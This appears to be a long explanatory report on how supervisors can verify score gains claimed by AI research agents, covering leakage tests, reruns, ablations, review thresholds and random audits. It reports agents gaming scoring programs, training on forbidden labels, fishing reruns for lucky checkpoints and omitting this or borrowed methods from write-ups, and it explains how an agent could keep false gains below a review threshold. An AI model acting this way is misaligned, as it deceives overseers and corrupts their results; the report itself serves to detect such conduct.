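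A sensitive search also produces false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a scan that searched everything agents could see during seven tasks for words that might indicate a leaked answer. The scan found 348 matches, about 50 per task. A person read them all and found no real leak. Some matches were the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for test cases they made up themselves.

To look for a leaked column, the experimenter measures how well each column predicts the target by itself, then removes the strongest one and retrains. In Korkmaz's simulated data on 40 people, each measured three times, a model trained on three columns of noise had an AUC of 0.54. Adding a column with each person's average outcome raised it to 0.92. Both runs kept each person's rows on the same side of the split, so checking the split would not have revealed the leak.

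A large drop shows that the model depends on the column, but the column may be legitimate. Removing whether the country was at war the previous year would hurt any forecast of civil war, even though a forecaster would have that information. Someone still has to find out when each value becomes known. The test can also miss a leak spread over many columns. In the earlier example with 20 selected noise features, removing the strongest one would lower the false 93% accuracy by less than a percentage point.

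### MLE-STAR's leakage checker

Reading the code can reveal a leak before the experiment runs. *MLE-STAR* uses a language model to check every script its agents write. The checker extracts the data preparation code, looks for improper use of test information and rewrites the code if it finds any. One script had filled in missing values with medians from the training and test rows combined, and the corrected version calculated its statistics from the training rows alone.

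The paper shows why the checker is needed with an example from Spaceship Titanic, a Kaggle practice contest to predict which passengers were transported to another dimension. With the checker off, an agent built features from the answer column, which does not exist in the test set.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 81.9% | 86.8% |
| Test accuracy | 80.3% | 73.4% |

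The apparent gain was 4.9 points, or 27% of the remaining validation error, which is within the range of the clean results in the AIRA2 audit. On the test set, the same change made the model 6.9 points worse. This single example shows how much damage a leak can do, but not how often the checker would catch one. The checker reads only the code that prepares the data, so it would probably have missed the faulty call to the log-loss function.

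### Splitting by time or group

A random split can hide leakage between related rows. To check for this, researchers can identify what will be new when people use the model, such as a new patient or a later year, and keep all data from the test patients or years out of training. If a gain shrinks sharply under the new split, the original test was probably easier than the real task.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of different mistakes on 2,047 data sets and ran a separate experiment on time-ordered data. In that experiment, random splits inflated AUC by an average of 0.023 on data sets whose patterns changed over time, and by almost nothing on the others.

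A lower score on the new split doesn't prove there was a leak, because predicting for new patients is often harder than for known ones. The experimenter should run the baseline on that split too and compare the gains. Grouping also shows how little of the data is independent. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases when the claim is about new people. If the data comes from three hospitals, holding out each one in turn gives three useful results, but three are too few to describe hospitals in general.

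Cross-validation with five groups of patients needs five training runs. If the experimenter also has to choose among 20 settings without using the test patients, each of the five rounds needs its own five-part cross-validation of every setting, followed by one final training run. The total is 5 × (5 × 20 + 1), or 505 runs.

The same principle applies to agents that learn from past tasks. Notes from old Kaggle contests may contain the winning method for the contest used to test the agent. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) recommends ordering the contests so that the agent learns only from those that the test contest could not have influenced.

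### Repeating with new seeds

Rerunning an experiment with new random seeds tests whether its gain came from luck. Roth found that picking the best of ten seeds raised AUC by an average of 0.045, with increases in 92% of the data sets. Scaling the features with statistics from all the data, a textbook example of leakage, changed AUC by at most 0.005. The seed effect disappeared once data sets had about 5,000 rows.

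To remove this effect, the experimenter runs the winner and the baseline with several seeds that the search has not used and compares their average results. A gain that came only from changing the seed from 42 to 137, for example, should disappear in this comparison.

Rerunning the same code can't expose a deterministic bug, because the bug affects every run in the same way. Suppose a bug adds 5 points to every score of the new method and random noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Averaging 25 runs cuts the noise to 0.04 points but leaves the full 5 points in the average, so the false gain looks more certain. Hambardzumyan and colleagues observed scoring bugs that gave perfect results regardless of how the data was split.

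Rerunning the agent from scratch is a stronger test, because the agent may write different code. A rerun would have cast doubt on the perfect FinQA score. It would not have cast doubt on the WSC result, because different agents can make the same mistake.

Rerunning an experiment with new seeds doesn't change the test rows. With 1,000 test rows and an accuracy of 80%, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points from the choice of rows alone. If a search picked a method because it happened to suit those rows, the method may keep its lead with any seed. The usual error bars can understate this uncertainty. Roth found that 95% intervals calculated from cross-validation in a common way contained the right value only 55% of the time.

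A second score from the same harness can also repeat the first score's error. The Infinity Machine gives each solution a public score and a private one. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan explains that, for problems a program can check exactly, the private score comes from rerunning the same program in a separate environment. The rerun can reveal that an agent misreported its result, but any fault in the program affects both scores. Adding a different metric can expose a mistake in the first metric's formula, but not wrong labels or a leaky split that both metrics share.

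### Scoring on newly collected data

New data can rule out memorised answers, copied rows and a lucky match with the old test set. Roth cites a 2019 study by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who collected new ImageNet test images using the original procedure. Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. The baseline therefore needs to be run on the new data as well, because an experimenter who saw only the new method's accuracy fall might wrongly reject a real gain.

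Collecting and labelling data can make this one of the most expensive tests, but a large gain needs much less data to confirm than a small one. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, about 200 new examples give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 80% to 90% accuracy. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 82% would take about 6,000.

If the way the data was collected may have caused the problem, the new data should also be collected differently. New photographs from a clinic that places rulers beside suspicious moles would not expose a model that relies on rulers. If the experimenter reuses the old scoring code, the faulty log-loss function will return 0.0 on the new data too.

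### Removing the claimed cause

An agent usually attributes its gain to a specific change. The experimenter can undo that change and keep everything else the same, including the data, seeds, amount of tuning and scoring code. If the gain remains, the agent's explanation is wrong. In the chatbot contest, replacing the agent's model with the simplest possible one would have left the score at 0.0.

In the Infinity Machine's chip-design task, agents tried to reduce the energy a circuit uses for each step of a matrix multiplication. The final improvement cut it from 188.2 to 128.8 femtojoules, a saving of 59.4. In separate tests, a new way of storing the inputs saved about 43 femtojoules and a new way of loading the weights saved about 16. Together they account for almost the whole saving, which is good evidence that the agents had identified its causes. Separately measured savings don't always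 add up to the total, because the effect of one change can depend on another.

Keeping everything else fixed makes the comparison much more precise. Korkmaz ran a leaky and a corrected version of an analysis of gene activity on the same 20 sets of splits. The leaky version had an AUC of 0.791 and the corrected one 0.611, a gap that variation between splits could not explain (95% interval 0.172 to 0.186).

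An ablation can identify the component that produced a gain, but it can't show that the component is legitimate. If an agent switches to a pretrained model that has memorised the test set, switching back removes the gain, just as it would if the model were really better.

Testing a component by disabling it takes at least one more run. *MLE-STAR* already does such runs, because one of its agents disables parts of a solution to find which has the most effect and should be improved next. A supervisor could use the same results to check the agent's explanation of a gain.

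### Rebuilding the experiment from its description

The most demanding test is to have someone write new code from the description of the experiment, without seeing the original code. Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if its code and data are available and the analysis is correct, so getting the same number from the same code is not enough. Rewriting the code can expose errors because a second programmer may not make the same ones. It would have exposed the log-loss bug if the scoring code had also been rewritten.

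A description can look correct even when the code is not. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) gives an example in which readers could interpret the text as a sound way of selecting features, although the procedure let test data influence training. Reading the text would not have revealed the problem. A programmer who reimplemented the method from the text would have found a lower score if they interpreted it in the sound way, but would otherwise have repeated the leak.

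A rebuild takes about as much computing as the original experiment, plus the programmer's time. Any leak in the data set carries over to the rebuild, as does whatever the pretrained model has memorised if the rebuild uses the same one. A failed rebuild is also hard to interpret, since the description may have left out an important setting.

Rebuilding only the scoring code is much cheaper. In the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, an agent that has never seen the scoring program receives the problem and the best solution, then writes its own program to check the solution. In the first autonomous run, this check cost $0.19 of the $9.86 total.

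### The tests compared

The table shows the result to expect from each test if the gain is real, and whether the test can detect each of the four other explanations. The last column covers the faulty log-loss function.

| Test | Result if the gain is real | Leakage | Contamination | Faulty or gamed scoring | Luck | Metric that always returns 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant or random predictor | Predictor scores at chance | No | No | Often | No | Yes |
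| Shuffled labels | Score falls to chance | Sometimes | No | Often | No | Yes |
| Duplicate search | No important overlap | Copies only | Only with the pretraining data | No | No | No |
| Removing the strongest feature | Depends on the feature | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No | Yes, because the score stays at 0.0 |
| Split by time or group | Gain remains | Often | Only if the split follows the model's training cutoff | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
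| New seeds | Gain remains | No | No | Rarely | Partly | No |
| New data, same scoring code | Gain remains | Often | Usually | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Removing the claimed cause | Gain disappears | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Independent rebuild | Gain remains | Often | Only with a different pretrained model | Often | Often | Yes, with new scoring code |

A supervisor who tested the perfect log-loss only with new seeds, a new split and new data would have wrongly confirmed it three times. Scoring a constant predictor would have revealed the error without training a model.

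### Combining two tests

Each result changes the odds of error in the same way the size of the gain did in the earlier formula. For illustration, suppose the probability of error is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1.

1. The experimenter scores the method on a fresh test set. Real gains pass this test 90% of the time and errors pass it 20% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.20 / 0.90, which lowers them to about 0.67 to 1. The probability of error is now 40%.
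2. Someone rebuilds the experiment independently. Real gains pass 80% of the time and errors 5%. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.80, which lowers them to about 0.042 to 1. The probability of error is now about 4%.

If the result had failed on the fresh test set, the probability of error would have risen from 75% to 96%. It would have been about 76% if the result had passed that test and then failed the rebuild.

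The 4% result assumes that the two tests fail independently. But fresh data exposes many leaks and memorised answers, so a large share of the errors that pass the first test may be scoring faults. If the rebuild reuses the original scoring code, those faults will pass the second test too. The next table assumes that an error shared by both tests passes the rebuild as often as a real gain does.

| Share of the remaining errors that the rebuild also shares | Probability of error after passing both tests |
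|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| A quarter | 17% |
| Half | 26% |
| All | 40% |

In the last row, the rebuild added no information, so the second test should avoid reusing parts of the first. If the first test used fresh data with the old scoring code, new scoring code is likely to add more information than another batch of data.

### Calibration in the Infinity Machine

The Infinity Machine's autonomous mode uses several checks because an agent writes the scoring program and no person has to approve it. The agent must supply at least four test cases with known outcomes, and the system runs the scoring program on all of them before the search begins. Valid solutions must get their exact known values, and invalid ones must be rejected or score no better than the starting solution. A second agent then tries to fool the program, and the system replays each attempt.

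Calibration can also measure how often a scoring program is wrong. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan tested the final version of the planet-scoring program on signals whose status was known. The program accepted 47 of 60 catalogued planet candidates and 30 of 49 known planets from a second set of images, so it would reject many real discoveries. It accepted none of 80 random fake signals. With a sample that small, the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as about 3.7%, and it could be higher for signals that an agent had designed to pass.

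These checks did not catch the reversed score in the sorting-network task. A network with n comparisons should have scored (186 − n) / 11 but scored (n − 175) / 11, so the record of 180 comparisons got 0.455 instead of 0.545.

Calibration passed because the program counted the comparisons correctly. The auditing agent assumed that the formula worked as intended and reported 0.545. After the search, the agent that wrote its own checker correctly confirmed that the best network was valid. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that the two scores differed but did not work out why. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in the chip-design task and cancelled that run before any agent started.

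Santhanalakshmi Ganesan now plans to add a check that better solutions get higher scores. The scoring program took about 15 seconds per network, so running it on the networks with 186 and 180 comparisons would have exposed the reversal in half a minute.

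## When a gain should trigger a check

These tests range from a few seconds of computing to a complete rebuild of the experiment. A supervisor who can't run every test on every result needs a review threshold, the size of gain above which a result must wait for a check. The right threshold depends on how likely an error is, how much work a check takes, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### A rule for deciding

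Let p be the probability that a result is false, L the loss from accepting a false result, c the cost of a check, and d the probability that the check exposes an error if there is one. Accepting the result unchecked costs pL on average. Checking it costs c, plus p(1 − d)L for the errors that the check misses. Checking is therefore cheaper when:

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs $50 and finds 80% of errors, and that accepting a false result would waste $5,000. The supervisor should check whenever p, the probability that the result is false, is above 50 / (0.8 × 5,000), or 1.25%. Many of the results worth checking will therefore turn out to be real.

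The earlier illustrative example, in which 2% of results were faulty, can turn this probability into a size of gain.

| Loss from a false result | Check when p exceeds | Gain at that point, real gains normal | Gain at that point, real gains fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 12.5% | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| $5,000 | 1.25% | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
| $50,000 | 0.125% | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

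With $5,000 at stake, the supervisor should start checking at gains of 1.1 or 1.3 points, depending on the shape of the distribution. Both are well below the size at which error becomes the more likely explanation. The error rate affects the threshold much more. With fat-tailed gains, the threshold is 2.7 points if 0.2% of results are faulty and 0.6 points if 10% are.

A threshold of 1.3 points would also keep the number of checks manageable. About 4.6% of results would exceed it, or four or five in a night of 100 experiments, and about one in five of those would be false.

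Some checks cost far less than $50. The independent check in the Infinity Machine's first autonomous run cost $0.19. If a false result wasted only the $9.86 spent on the run and the check found 80% of errors, it would be worth running whenever p exceeded 2.4%. The two audits of the scoring program in that run cost more, at $1.32 and $0.58.

The value of d depends on the kind of error. It is almost zero for rerunning with new seeds to check for a scoring bug, so that check is a waste of money at any value of p.

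### The cost of holding back a real result

A check can also harm a real result by delaying it or wrongly rejecting it. Let D be the cost of delaying a real result, f the probability that a real result fails the check, and R the loss from rejecting it. The rule becomes:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p)(D + fR)

Suppose a delay costs $50 and the check rejects 5% of real results, at a loss of $2,000 each. With the other figures unchanged, the supervisor should check when p exceeds 4.8% instead of 1.25%. If real gains are fat-tailed, this raises the gain that should trigger a check from 1.3 points to 2.1.

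If the result might be a major advance worth $50,000, p would have to exceed about 40%. This is a reason not to delete a result after one failed check. If a failure leads to a second check instead, the supervisor is much less likely to lose a real advance, and checking becomes worthwhile at a lower p.

A supervisor can also lose less time to checks by having the agent set a suspicious result aside and continue from the best result that has passed a check. If an agent that runs 12 experiments an hour instead stopped at 11 p.m. and waited for a person until 7 a.m., it would lose 96 experiments. If the gain proves real, the only loss is that the overnight experiments did not build on it.

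### Losses that grow as the search continues

In a search like Karpathy's, every later experiment starts from the best result so far, so a false result can waste all the experiments that follow. If n experiments build on it before anyone notices, at a cost of k each, the loss is:

L = L₀ + n × k

If L₀, the loss from the false result alone, is $500, a $50 check is worthwhile only when p exceeds 12.5%. If another 450 experiments would build on the result at $10 each, L rises to $5,000 and the threshold falls to 1.25%. The check should come before those experiments, because a later check can't recover the money spent on them.

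Some searches don't always build on the top result, but they still favour high scores. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan gives the rule that the Infinity Machine uses to choose the next solution to improve. The probability of choosing a solution is proportional to:

σ(10(s − m)) / (1 + b)

In this formula, s is the solution's score, m is the average of the three highest scores, b is the number of solutions already built on it, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). If nine solutions have valid scores of 0.6, a tenth has a false score of 0.9, and the system has not built on any of them, the tenth has a 27% chance of selection, compared with 10% if all ten were equally likely.

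If the system builds on the false solution and the new version inherits the fault, two solutions score 0.9 and together have a 51% chance of selection. Dividing by 1 + b is meant to spread work across solutions, but it doesn't help much here because each faulty copy starts with b = 0.

### Review thresholds in use

The Infinity Machine can propose changes to its own prompts, tools and notes. It tests each change on two sets of tasks, scored from 0 to 1, and holds the change for human review if the gain is more than 0.3. Smaller gains can take effect automatically if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the new version costs no more than 1.5 times as much to run.

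Santhanalakshmi Ganesan reports only one change that reached this test. It raised the score on the first set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944, a gain of 0.017, and left the score on the second at 1.000. The system rejected the change because it doubled the running cost.

The 0.3 threshold could not have stopped any change at that stage. The score on the first set was already 0.927, so a perfect score would have been a gain of only 0.073, and the second set left no room for improvement. A threshold based on the share of remaining error would still work near the top of the scale, because a perfect score on the first set would remove 100% of the error. The rule also covers only the system's changes to itself, so it did not apply to the eight research improvements that came from flawed scoring.

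*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents try to speed up 722 pieces of scientific and machine-learning code. Its harness flags a timing as suspect if it is less than half the minimum time that the hardware's memory speed allows. It also flags any speedup above 2,000× on an ordinary processor or 16,000× on a graphics processor as implausible. Other checks look for forbidden use of a graphics processor and for suspicious commands in the code.

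These checks sent 54 of 10,633 submissions, or 0.5%, to a person for inspection. At $50 per inspection, this would cost $2,700, compared with more than $530,000 for inspecting every submission.

Budanaz and colleagues describe two kinds of cheating, neither of which was discovered because of an enormous speedup. In one, two programs secretly used the graphics processor in a test meant for the CPU. In the other, an agent tried to learn hidden test settings from the running times reported by the scoring tool. It gained nothing, because the final test used different secret inputs, and its final answer was no faster than the baseline. The paper doesn't report how many of the 54 submissions were cheating, faulty or legitimate, so nobody can calculate the rate of false alarms from it.

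When the team deliberately weakened the protections and reused the same inputs in every timed run, one program that summed a list of numbers seemed 5,309 times faster than the baseline. It had stored its answer and returned it when the inputs repeated. On new inputs, it was 20 times faster. A 5,309-fold speedup would exceed the limit for ordinary processors, but changing the inputs removes the false part of a gain whatever its size.

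A much lower limit would have delayed legitimate work. Budanaz and colleagues gave one model the same text-search problem 20 times, and the speedups of its programs ranged from 0.51× to almost 100×. The fastest programs used better algorithms and ran on many processor cores at once.

The leak detector in *AppSci-Bench*, a benchmark in which AI models build other AI agents, has a deliberately low threshold, and all 348 of its hits were false alarms. At $2 of someone's time per hit, reading them all would cost about $700. If the hits were independent, the true share of leaks among hits could still be as high as 0.9%. At that rate, and with a reader who recognises 80% of leaks, the reading would be worthwhile if a missed leak cost more than about $290. The scan ran before any scored run, and a leak could have spoiled every model's result on a task, so the extra reading was probably justified.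 But because there were apparently no leaks to find, the scan doesn't show how well the detector would catch one.

### Errors with modest effects

An obvious objection to a review threshold is that many errors produce gains too small to reach it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) provide a good test in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. The agents could measure their progress on a second labelled file but were not allowed to train on it. The final score came from a hidden set of one million flights.

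| Programs in the main study of 312 runs | AUC on the hidden flights |
|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.7148 |
| Best of the 302 runs that followed the data rules | 0.7695 |
| Five runs that calculated features from the flights they were scoring | 0.7116 to 0.8036 |
| Five runs that trained on the forbidden labels | 0.7855 to 0.8293 |

The five runs that trained on the forbidden labels removed 25% to 40% of the starting program's error. AlexNet removed 36% of the previous winner's error, so a general limit strict enough to catch all five runs would also have caught AlexNet. A supervisor with hundreds of runs of the same task could set a better limit, but only by already knowing which runs had followed the rules. The seven highest scores all came from rule-breaking runs, so a limit just above the best permitted score would have caught exactly those seven.

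Only 3% of the runs broke the rules, yet someone who drew ten runs at random and kept the best would have chosen a rule-breaking one about 20% of the time.

Testing on fresh data would not have exposed these runs, since none of them had access to the hidden flights. The forbidden labels came from the same year as those flights, so training on them may have produced a real gain, even though the agent had no permission to use them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also considered flagging any run that scored more than 0.03 higher on the second file than on the hidden flights. This would have missed two runs that trained on the forbidden labels and excluded two that followed the rules.

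The violations were found by running two automatic traces on every program the agents delivered, whatever its score, and reading every hit. Seven hits turned out to be false alarms or permitted uses.

*AppSci-Bench* shows that false gains can be small. In one part of the study, Claude Opus 4.8 built agents, wrote its own tests for them and kept a new version only if it scored higher on those tests. In 6 of 24 steps, the score on the model's tests rose while the score on held-out tests did not change. One of these false gains was 54.9 points on an invoice-checking task, and another was 1.1 points on contract review. A check triggered by gains above 10 points would have caught only the first. The average gain per agent was 16.9 points on the model's own tests and 3.2 points on the held-out tests.

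Smaller errors usually do less damage, which lowers L and is a reasonable argument for thresholds in a one-off comparison. The argument is less convincing for a search that adds up a hundred small improvements, or for a program that fails completely in some situations. In one HPCAgent-Bench task, agents had to find the first number in a list that exceeded a given value. They could read the program that generated the practice lists, which always put the only match in the same part of the list. Twelve final answers searched that part first, so they would be wrong whenever an earlier match existed. A limit on speed could not have caught these answers, but Budanaz and colleagues did so by planting earlier matches in the test lists.

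### Staying below the threshold

An agent that knows the threshold can keep its false gains below it, much as the PetFinder.my team used its stolen answers sparingly.

Splitting a gain into steps also avoids a review. Two changes that each raised the Infinity Machine's score by 0.25 would add up to 0.5 without triggering one. The supervisor can prevent this by measuring each gain from the last version a person checked instead of from the previous version.

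Keeping the threshold secret helps only for a while. Each time the system holds back a result, the agent can learn that the threshold is below that gain, and after a few attempts it would know roughly where the threshold is.

A search that rejects every score above a plausibility threshold and keeps the highest one left favours false scores just below the threshold, even if nobody intends to deceive. The best result of a long search therefore deserves a check even when its gain is below the threshold.

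### Uneven scrutiny and blind analysis

Checking only surprisingly large gains also distorts the record. Suppose 20 of 1,000 experiments are faulty, and the fault raises the score in ten and lowers it in the other ten. In the fat-tailed example, checking every gain above 1.3 points would remove about seven of the ten inflated results. The ten lowered results would stay in the record as failed ideas, although some of those ideas may have been good. The supervisor could reduce this bias by also checking unexpectedly large losses, like the one in Wikipedia's donation test.

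Physicists faced this problem long before anyone used AI agents. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) recall in *Blind analysis* that Richard Feynman and others noticed that new measurements of physical constants were often closer to the published values than the measurement error should have allowed.

Feynman gave an example in a 1974 speech. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later measurements rose only gradually to the right value. According to Feynman, physicists who got a value far above Millikan's looked for a mistake until they found one, but looked less hard when their value was close to his. Each correction may have been justified, but mistakes that brought a value closer to Millikan's were more likely to go unnoticed.

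Blind analysis prevents this by having a computer program alter the data or the labels to hide the true result. In the definition Christensen quotes, researchers don't see that result until they have made all their decisions and debugged all their programs. Inside Higher Ed reports that the method is common in several areas of physics. The social psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter want other sciences to adopt it.

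Adding a secret number to all of the new method's scores keeps researchers from ending their search for bugs just because a result matches their expectations. Suppose the baseline has an accuracy of 80.0%, the new method really scores 83.0%, and the secret number is −2.3. The researchers see 80.7%. They can still compare versions of their method, because the same number is added to each, but they don't know how far the method is ahead of the baseline. Once they have fixed the code, they remove the secret number and accept the result.

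For a research agent, the reviewer can work blind, deciding from the code whether it is sound before seeing the score, while the search runs as usual. But the size of the gain is evidence too, and a blind reviewer would not know that a log-loss was exactly zero. The harness should therefore still test the true score against any known ceiling, and the supervisor should apply the review threshold after the blind review. If the revealed score leads to further checks, that should be recorded.

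### Random audits

A simpler remedy is to check some results at random, whatever their gains. If a supervisor audits a share *a* of the results and each audit finds an error with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one of *m* false results is:

1 − (1 − a × d)ᵐ

With a 10% audit rate and an 80% detection rate, a single false result has an 8% chance of being caught. An agent that produces 20 false results has an 81% chance of being caught at least once, and it can't lower that chance by keeping each gain small. The 81% figure assumes that the audits succeed or fail independently, so it is too high if all 20 results share a fault that the audit can't detect.

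Most of these audits lose money if judged only by the cost rule. In the fat-tailed example, a 1-point gain has a 0.6% probability of error. With $5,000 at stake, auditing it prevents an average loss of about $24 but costs $50. The main reason to run these audits anyway is to measure the error rate, which is an input to the rule. A supervisor can't estimate that rate by auditing only suspicious results, because the rate among large gains is too high to apply to ordinary results, and small gains that were never checked would appear to have no errors.

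Audits can cover the tasks as well as the results. Budanaz and colleagues routinely tested the problems they had taken from older benchmarks, without waiting for a suspicious gain, and found 18 that a program had passed while ignoring its input.

A small number of audits leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 60 random audits in a row find no errors, and each had an 80% chance of catching an error if there was one, the true error rate could still be about 6%.

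## How well agents and reviewers catch false gains

The rule for deciding when to check a result depends on d, the probability that a check exposes an error if there is one. The worked examples use 80% for d. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured how often AI auditors and human reviewers find errors in an agent's work. Others have tested whether agents doubt their own results, which would take less work than any review.

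### Agents that overstate their results

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper, three of which failed. In one case, the agents kept testing a hypothesis even though their baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks. A large gain over such a poor baseline means little, because fixing the baseline could also produce one. The agents also reported that a mean absolute error of exactly zero confirmed a hypothesis. Like the log-loss of 0.0 in the chatbot contest, that figure should have prompted a search for a bug.

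Newer models can recognise that a result is inflated and still report it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The target was SDPO, a method that researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it slowed training considerably, and the part of the method that kept to the task achieved only 15% at similar training times. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

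Both models had repeated near-identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances at a lucky score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some metrics, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye do not settle whether the models were cheating or confused.

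The evidence against Sol's gain was in the transcripts. The gain's size would not have raised suspicion, because human researchers had just achieved one about three times as large.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO, which it apparently remembered from training. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. A supervisor who confirmed the gain on fresh data could still have wrongly credited the agent with a discovery.

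### Agents that retire their own claims

Agents were more cautious in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers that were not yet public, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

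The papers were poor, but the team found no significant gaming in the logs or code. The agents dropped their ambitious initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. In one project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Many published papers on metric learning had not made such an equal comparison. In the other project, a replication seemed to reverse the main finding, so the agent spot-checked the statistics and found an error.

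The main agents also caught five false or invented results from their subagents. They had explicit instructions to double-check the subagents' work, so this doesn't show that they would have checked it unprompted.

Each agent could also send its finished paper to a reviewing subagent, which saw only the paper and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the faults the human experts later raised. For example, it and a human expert both called one paper's choice of personality traits "hand-picked". But it mostly gave a weak reject to papers the experts rejected outright, and it listed serious faults among minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

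Kirgis and colleagues point out that these reviews can't show whether the reviewer can tell good research from bad. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The agents' doubts also led them to abandon promising ideas after small, weak tests. After a few failed attempts, one concluded that the kind of solution it was looking for did not exist, which the human expert called "a huge leap". An agent that reasons this way could discard a real gain.

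In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of the write-up, but it reported a negative result when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of their two questions. The tasks may explain the difference, since Epoch AI asked the model to beat a score and Kirgis and colleagues asked it to write a paper that would satisfy reviewers, but there are too few runs to be sure.

A good test of an agent's judgment should penalise both too little doubt and too much. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), agents work out a material's thermal properties using a few heating experiments and a simulator. Sometimes the simulator is wrong, for example because it omits a glued joint in the real sample. In the control tasks nothing is wrong, so an agent can't succeed by distrusting everything. When the simulator left out physics that affected the real sample, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their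 default settings.

### Less gaming in AIDE²

An agent may also game its score less even if nobody aimed for that. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent's code and keeps the versions that score best on hidden data. The team then had several versions write GPU kernels, a type of task that had not been used to select them. Each agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The team put the kernels into programs that train complete models and checked how much of the speedup remained.

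| Agent | Rate of gaming | Approximate number of 38 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% | 21 |
| Version 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Version 85, the final one | 32% | 12 |
| Agent developed by people | 39% | 15 |

The final version's lead over the human-built agent is only about three cases, which could easily be luck. The fall from 21 cases to 12 is better evidence of a change, although the cases may not be independent if the same kernel appears in several training programs. The measure also doesn't measure intent, because it compares a kernel's speedup in isolation with its benefit in use.

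Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which changes lowered the rate. One new feature penalises a candidate for scoring far from the median of the top candidates, which looks like a direct application of Twyman's law. But the penalty never changed which candidate the agent selected.

Suppose, for example, that the median is 0.70, one candidate scores 0.72 and another scores a suspicious 0.90. If the penalty is half the distance from the median, their adjusted scores are 0.71 and 0.80, so the suspicious candidate still ranks first. If the penalty is 1.5 times the distance, the adjusted scores are 0.69 and 0.60, and the order reverses. A mild penalty, like ordinary shrinkage, lowers the highest score but still leaves it ranked first.

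AIDE² also repaired a fault in its operators' code. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that it described as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". The patch was useful, but the fault had been lowering the agent's score, so the agent also stood to gain from fixing it. Part of the final version's higher score on the tasks used for selection may come from the patch. The agent's results on four outside benchmarks are better evidence that it had improved.

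Whether an agent reports a fault that helps it is a harder test of its honesty. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan counted four times when The Infinity Machine's agents gamed lenient scoring programs. In the planet search, an agent recorded the loophole in its notebook, where a supervisor could have found it, but exploited it anyway.

### Four failure modes in two AI scientists

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research and write papers about it. The AI Scientist v2 is from Sakana AI, which also made the AI CUDA Engineer. The researchers invented a task so that neither system could have seen it before. A program had to learn a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others. They then set up separate conditions to test for four kinds of failure.

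One study tested two systems for leakage by flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that a system that hadn't trained on the test data could reach only about 80% or 70% accuracy. Neither system trained on the test data. But in seven of 40 runs, a system used only part of the data or made up its own, and some of the resulting papers did not disclose this.

Four of those seven runs reported accuracies of 97% to 100%, at least 20 points above the ceiling. Two others exceeded it by a point or less, and one scored 66%, below its ceiling of 70%. A supervisor who compared scores with the ceiling would have caught the first four but could easily have missed the other three.

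The researchers also tested how the systems choose among their own experiments. They took sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

| System | Chose the worst candidate, original scores | Chose the worst candidate, reversed scores |
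|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0% | 49% |

Both systems were using test scores to select results, so the test set no longer counted as held-out data.

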